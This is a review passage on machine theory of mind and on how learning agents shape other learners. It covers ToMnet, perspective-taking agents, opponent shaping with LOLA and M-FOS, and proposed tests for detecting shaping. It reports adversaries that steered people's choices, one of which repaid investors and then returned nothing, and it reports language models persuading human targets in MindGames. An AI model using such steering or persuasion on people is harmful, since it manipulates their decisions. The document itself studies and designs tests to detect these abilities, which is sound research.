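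*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gives more direct evidence that a learning algorithm can steer people. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people learn, trained adversaries against these models, and then let the adversaries interact with real people. In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it still got 157 people to choose its target square 70% of the time, partly by assigning the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to pick that square and so would not see them. In the second task, 139 people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. They made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order of the symbols and 9.5 when the order was random. In the third, people invested money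 with the adversary over ten rounds, and it decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round, while one trained to equalise earnings left a smaller gap between itself and the investor. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries with the standard methods DQN and A2C rather than LOLA or M-FOS, but the set-up resembles M-FOS's meta-game, with a model of human learning as the substitute opponent.

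## What false-belief tests register, and what would detect shaping

Dezfouli and colleagues judged their adversaries by what people ended up doing. Most tests of theory of mind in machines instead measure whether a system can predict what an agent with a false belief will do. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### ToMnet and the objects that move out of sight

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer called ToMnet, which watches other agents and predicts what they will do but takes no actions of its own. It consists of three neural networks. The character net turns the record $\tau_j$ of each past episode into a vector and adds the vectors up:

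$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j)$$

The mental state net reads the current episode so far, together with the character vector, and produces a second vector:

$$e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}})$$

The prediction net takes both vectors and the current state of the world. It predicts the agent's next action, the object the agent will eventually take and the squares it will visit on the way. All three networks learn together from recorded behaviour.

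Both vectors mattered. In an experiment with several kinds of agent, the full ToMnet typically assigned a probability of 48% to the action an unfamiliar agent took, compared with 33% for the prediction net alone. Shuffling the vectors, so that ToMnet predicted one agent's actions from another agent's record, lowered the figure to 13%. Guessing among the five possible actions would give 20%.

For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used small mazes with four coloured objects and a subgoal. They had trained each agent by reinforcement learning to reach the subgoal and then take an object of its preferred colour. The agent had a memory but could see only a window of five by five squares around itself, while ToMnet could see the whole maze. Whenever the agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly change places. If this happened outside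 its window, the agent set off for the place where it had last seen its object.

The researchers then arranged a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent that prefers blue sees the blue object, walks away from it to the subgoal, and either does or does not miss a swap behind its back, depending on how far it has walked. The measure is how much the swap reduces the probability $\pi$ that the agent turns back:

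$$\Delta = \frac{\pi(\text{back} \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(\text{back} \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(\text{back} \mid \text{no swap})}$$

Suppose the agent turns back with probability 0.8 if nothing has moved and 0.2 if it has seen the blue object disappear. Then $\Delta$ is 75% for a swap in view. For a swap out of view, it should be zero because the agent hasn't seen the change. An observer that used only the blue object's true location would predict 75% in both cases.

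The agents behaved as expected, and ToMnet predicted the pattern correctly. It also predicted the pattern for swaps in ordinary mazes, but somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent. It correctly predicted that agents that had missed a swap would change course later. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred each one's range from its past behaviour.

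Most surprisingly, ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training data contained no swaps. This version meets the condition from the corridor example with Bob and the two coins, where swapping the coins was informative only if the observer had never trained on swaps.

The network may have learned something equivalent to "agents act on what they have seen", or it may have learned that agents react to objects within a couple of squares and otherwise head for wherever they last passed their favourite colour. Both rules give the right answer in the maze, so it is still unclear what the network learned. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) cites ToMnet in arguing that a predictive model without any causal understanding can solve false-belief tasks. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the architecture as very straightforward and attribute the result to the network watching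 competent agents whose view is limited.

The last experiment in "Machine Theory of Mind" trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour alone. ToMnet learned to predict them even when they were wrong. However, the reports came from a separate output that had no effect on what the agents did. ToMnet also needed the agents' actual reports as training data, which a rival would be unlikely to provide.

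ToMnet needs far more data than a child does. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that it needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned this way would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

### A subordinate that learns what a dominant can see

ToMnet's developers left it to future work to put such a model inside an agent that acts. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) instead trained an acting agent on a task based on Hare, Call and Tomasello's experiment, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The agent plays the subordinate. It gains 1,000 points for taking food that the dominant can't see, loses 1,000 for taking food that the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 points with each step.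 The dominant sees everything in the half of the grid that it faces, so the subordinate has to combine where the dominant is, which way it is facing and where the food is.

Labash and colleagues compared agents whose vision and movement each used either the agent's own position and heading or fixed map coordinates. Only the agent that used its own position and heading for both learned the task well. It took the food in 93.4% of cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of cases where it was not. Probes could also decode from the network's hidden layers whether the dominant agent saw the food.

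In a side experiment, the researchers trained the network only to answer whether the dominant could see the food, without having to move. It reached more than 90% accuracy after four passes through the data with the map view, but only about 83% after twenty with the view from the agent's own position. The map view therefore made the judgement easier to learn, even though it was not the best format for acting on it.

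This agent's success is weaker evidence of theory of mind than ToMnet's. The dominant never moves or acts, and the punishment is part of the reward. A security camera with the same field of view could replace the dominant without changing the task. The dominant may be unaware of the food but never has a false belief, so the test covers only ignorance.

The agent also trained for 20 million steps on this one task. Labash and colleagues point out that children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training, so they call their agent's ability "level 0" perspective taking.

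### What the tests hold fixed

Mao and colleagues compare the Sally-Anne task with three simulated versions, one of which is ToMnet's. All three versions move something. In one, the coloured doors change places while an agent is fetching a red key for a red door. The belief in these tests is always about where an object is. Mao and colleagues also complain that the field has no standard set of tests, which makes it hard to compare models.

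The observed agent doesn't learn, either. ToMnet's agents had finished training before ToMnet observed them, and Rabinowitz and colleagues assume that none of an agent's internal state carries over from one episode to the next. Within an episode, an agent can discover that its object has gone, but its rule for responding stays the same. LOLA and M-FOS are designed to change that rule.

Finally, the tests score either a prediction or a single choice. ToMnet is scored on predicting the next move, and Labash and colleagues' agent on taking or leaving the food. Neither score depends on how the test subject's actions affect the other agent's later behaviour. ToMnet has no actions, so it could not affect that behaviour anyway.

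### A game with nothing hidden

An ordinary false-belief test can't be applied to a fully observed prisoner's dilemma, because the test requires a fact that one player is wrong about. In the iterated game that Foerster and colleagues used, both players see both moves after every round, and the payoffs never change.

Suppose Alice has just cooperated while Bob defected, and a tester asks what Bob will do next. An observer who reasons from what Bob saw and one who reasons only from what really happened would both look up Bob's probability of cooperating after that outcome, so the question cannot distinguish between them. The Sally-Anne task would have the same problem if Sally had watched Anne move the marble.

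The tester could give Bob a false belief by showing on his screen that Alice defected when she actually cooperated. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, he will now defect, and only an observer who keeps track of what Bob saw will expect it. A trained LOLA agent would fail this test. It consists of five probabilities that depend on the actual outcome of the last round, so it has no input for what Bob thinks the outcome was. Yet the same agent may have steered its opponent's learning throughout training. ToMnet might easily learn to pass the test, but it could not steer another agent.

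### Does a naive learner have a false belief?

The prisoner's dilemma may involve a false belief that testers have missed by looking in the wrong place. Lu and colleagues write that naive learners assume other agents are "static between episodes". That assumption is false when the other agent is M-FOS, which exploits the mistake. The naive learner adjusts to the partner it has just met, but that partner may behave differently by the time the adjustment takes effect. Sally makes a similar mistake when she looks for her marble in the basket where she left it, unaware that it has been moved.

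This comparison is flawed because the naive learner doesn't store the assumption anywhere. Its update rule just lacks a term for the other agent's changes. If that omission counted as an assumption, a sundial would also assume that nobody will turn it. Sally will give up her belief as soon as she looks in the basket, but the learner's rule stays the same after a thousand episodes in which its partner has changed every time. No evidence can correct the supposed assumption, and it has no effect on behaviour separate from the rule's.

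A better candidate is what the learner expects of a particular partner, such as a Q-learner's estimate that cooperation yields high reward. If the partner changes, further experience can correct that estimate.

One could build a false-belief test on this by switching a partner's policy instead of moving a marble. A learner would first train against tit-for-tat until it cooperated 90% of the time, whatever happened in the last round. Between episodes, the experimenter would replace its partner with one that always defects, then ask an observer how the learner will play in the next episode. An observer who considers only the new partner will expect the learner to defect, since that is now the best reply, while one who keeps track of what the learner has encountered will expect it to cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. Asking about the episode after that would test whether the observer also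 understands how the learner learns.

The timing of M-FOS's switch to defection is consistent with a correct answer to the first question, but M-FOS could have learned that timing from reward alone. Researchers would need to run the test in a game like the Coin Game, where M-FOS has no access to the learner's policy, and measure the prediction separately.

### Predicting and intervening

Ho and colleagues argue that planning to change someone's mind requires a causal model, while prediction does not. If so, someone might pass a false-belief task and still be poor at choosing interventions. Wu and colleagues tested this using an asymmetry between causing an action and preventing it. To get Anne to go to the post office, you have to make her believe it is open and give her something she wants to post. If she already plans to go, changing either the belief or the desire is enough to stop her.

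In one of their stories, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and the bananas are in a basket. The aim is to get the monkey to go to a chair. Putting grapes on the chair gives it the right belief, and taking the bananas away makes it want grapes. In other stories, the aim is to get an animal to leave a place where it already has a snack. Participants chose between a puppet who always said two changes were necessary and another who said one was enough. The table shows how often each group chose two changes.

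| Group | To cause an action | To prevent an action |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 89% | 53% |
| Ages 8–10 | 94% | 63% |
| Ages 5–7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children distinguished the two aims, but the younger children did not. Choosing two changes to prevent an action isn't really a mistake, since the second change has no downside and might help. The evidence is therefore the difference between the two columns, which is close to zero for the youngest group.

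Children usually pass false-belief tasks by the age of five, so the younger group should have been able to predict what Sally would do. Even so, their difficulty lay partly in prediction, specifically in imagining a new belief and a new desire at once. In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues asked other children aged five to seven only to predict whether a proposed change would work. The children correctly expected a single change to be better at preventing an action than at causing one, but they did not expect two changes together to be better than one at causing an action. The study shows that a false-belief task is too easy to measure what planning requires, but it does not show that prediction and planning are separate abilities.

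*Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* extends an existing model of how people reason about emotions to cover how they choose interventions. The extended model closely matched people's choices, which suggests that people could use the same underlying model to predict emotions and to change them.

Among artificial agents, LookAhead and LOLA are still the clearest example of the difference between predicting an opponent's learning and shaping it. They would score equally on a test that measured only their forecasts of the opponent's next learning step, although only LOLA is designed to influence that step.

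### MindGames: scoring a change of mind

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a persuasion game that scores the outcome of an intervention. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, and each player may like, dislike or not care about each of these. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

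Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. If the persuader mentions that A will speed up development and that C will reduce safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader also mentions that B increases both speed and trust, the target chooses B instead. The researchers selected the games so that the persuader fails if it says either nothing or everything.

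The target is a simple program that always picks the proposal that best fits its values, given the information it has. It answers questions truthfully but offers no other information. The persuader can see the target's information and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition. A persuader that disclosed six facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time.

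People succeeded in 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model that reasons before it answers, won 78% of the revealed games but did no better than chance in the hidden ones. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's later model o3 (April 2025) and added human targets. Some of these people played a role with assigned values, and others decided according to their own values. The table shows success rates.

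| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When the target was a program, o3 failed if it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts. Yet it persuaded human targets at least as well as people did. It did significantly better than people in the revealed condition, although the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. When human targets played a role in the hidden condition, o3 asked about what they knew or wanted less than once every two games.

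Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed without planning with theory of mind. The results with human targets support this, because these targets often volunteer what they want and may go along with a persuader when they have nothing to lose. The same applies to human persuaders. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen given the hidden-condition conversations with people playing a role. It would have agreed in only 2% of cases, whether the persuader was a person or o3.

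It is less clear what o3 lacks. The revealed condition also requires an intervention, since the persuader has to pick the two facts that will change the target's choice, and o3 did this well. Its failure in the hidden condition could come from lacking a causal model of the target. It could also come from poor planning over several steps or the target's unhelpfully terse replies, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. Newer models may do better.

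MindGames is closer to a test for shaping than ToMnet's maze, because the score depends on changing the other player's internal state. But in the version with the program, only the target's information changes, while its values and way of choosing stay fixed. That makes the game closer to the belief shaping of D-BOS than to LOLA. The persuader also never has to give up reward, even to ask a question, whereas a shaper often has to accept a lower reward now to get a more favourable opponent later.

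### Opponents of graded sophistication

Another approach has the subject play repeatedly against opponents that learn in more and less sophisticated ways. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, did this with 39 lemurs, monkeys and apes from seven species. A familiar keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand, and the animal chose a hand. Each session had 60 rounds, and an algorithm determined which hand the keeper used.

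The simplest algorithm favoured one hand 65% of the time. The second, called 0-ToM, tracked how often the animal chose each hand and hid the fruit in the one chosen less often. The third, 1-ToM, treated the animal as a 0-ToM player trying to predict the keeper, and tried to outguess it. The animals did not know which algorithm they were facing. Only the first had a fixed bias that they could learn through simple reinforcement.

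On average, the animals beat the biased algorithm and lost about equally to the other two, which human adults had beaten in an earlier experiment. Simulations showed that a player without theory of mind would produce roughly these results, but so would a player with some theory of mind that thinks the keeper is trying to feed it and therefore repeats its choices to make itself easy to predict. The results therefore don't establish that the animals fail to reason about the keeper. Species with larger brains won less often overall.

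To distinguish these explanations, Devaine and colleagues measured how strongly each choice depended on the keeper's past choices and on the animal's own, then compared how well different learning models predicted the sequence of choices. They concluded that the most advanced animals have a precursor of theory of mind that falls short of the human kind, and that brain volume predicts it better than a species' social group size does.

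An artificial agent's average score can be misleading even when its opponents are well chosen. Researchers could use the method to test whether an agent, such as M-FOS or a language model, adapts to what its opponent expects, and they would not need access to the agent's parameters.

Hide-and-seek is poorly suited to detecting shaping, though. If a keeper always hides the fruit in the hand that the animal did not choose last time, an animal that switches hands every round will always find it. Each choice influences the keeper's next one, but the animal never has to plan for this, because the choice that wins now also sets up the next win. A test for shaping should use opponents that learn, in a game where steering them means giving up some reward at first. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, because a player who wants to teach its opponent to cooperate has to give up some of the reward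 from defecting.

### A learning partner and a frozen one

The most direct test for shaping compares an agent's performance against a partner that is still learning with its performance against the same partner when learning is switched off. If the agent's success depends on changing the partner, that success should disappear when the partner cannot learn.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player whose partner is frozen at permanent defection gets −2 a round by defecting and −3 by cooperating, so it can't average more than −2. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner that kept updating, which is 1.49 points a round more than any player could earn from the frozen partner.

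This is only an illustration: the −2 comes from the payoff table, not an experiment, and the result depends heavily on when the partner is frozen. If the partner is frozen while cooperating unconditionally, a player can defect in every round and get 0, which is better than −0.51. If it is frozen while cooperating at random half the time, the best possible average is −1. A fair comparison would freeze copies of the learner at many points in its training.

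Even then, a large difference would show only that the partner's learning contributes to M-FOS's score. It would not show that M-FOS models its partner, tracks that learning or chooses its moves because of it, since Press and Dyson's fixed extortion strategy also earns more from a learner than from a permanent defector.

In a stricter version, researchers would save the learner's policy after every episode with M-FOS, then have another agent play against the saved policies in the same order, regardless of what that agent does. Psychologists who study animal learning call this a yoked control. The recorded partner still reacts to moves within an episode, but the new agent cannot influence how the partner's policy changes from one episode to the next.

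We could then measure how much reward an agent gives up to shape a learner. By the estimate in the previous section, constant defection would score −0.11 a round if the learner kept cooperating regardless, so M-FOS gives up about 0.4 points a round to keep a live learner cooperating. An agent trained only on recordings would have no reason to give up these points. If agents trained with live learners did give them up, the best explanation would be that their actions influence how the learners learn.

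A recording distinguishes shaping from adaptation to a changing partner, but telling a planned sacrifice from a habit reinforced by reward would still require changing the agent's goal without retraining it.

### Giving one agent both tests

None of the shaping experiments discussed here included a false-belief test. ToMnet cannot be tested for shaping, and the dominant agent in Labash and colleagues' experiment did not learn, so there was no learning to shape. The closest case is Ogawa and Kameda's study, in which students did a false-belief task and also played against a program that learned, but the researchers did not measure whether the students steered the program's learning.

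A larger version of the Coin Game could combine the two tests. Both players would have a limited view, one would learn between episodes, and researchers would occasionally move a coin while the learner was looking elsewhere. The false-belief test would require the other agent to anticipate where the learner will go for the moved coin. To test for shaping, researchers would also compare how that agent plays with a live partner and with a recorded one.

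An agent that passes both tests could be relying on one model of its partner or on two unrelated skills. Researchers could test this by locating the part of the agent's memory that tracks what the partner has seen, disabling it, and checking whether the agent can still shape its partner.
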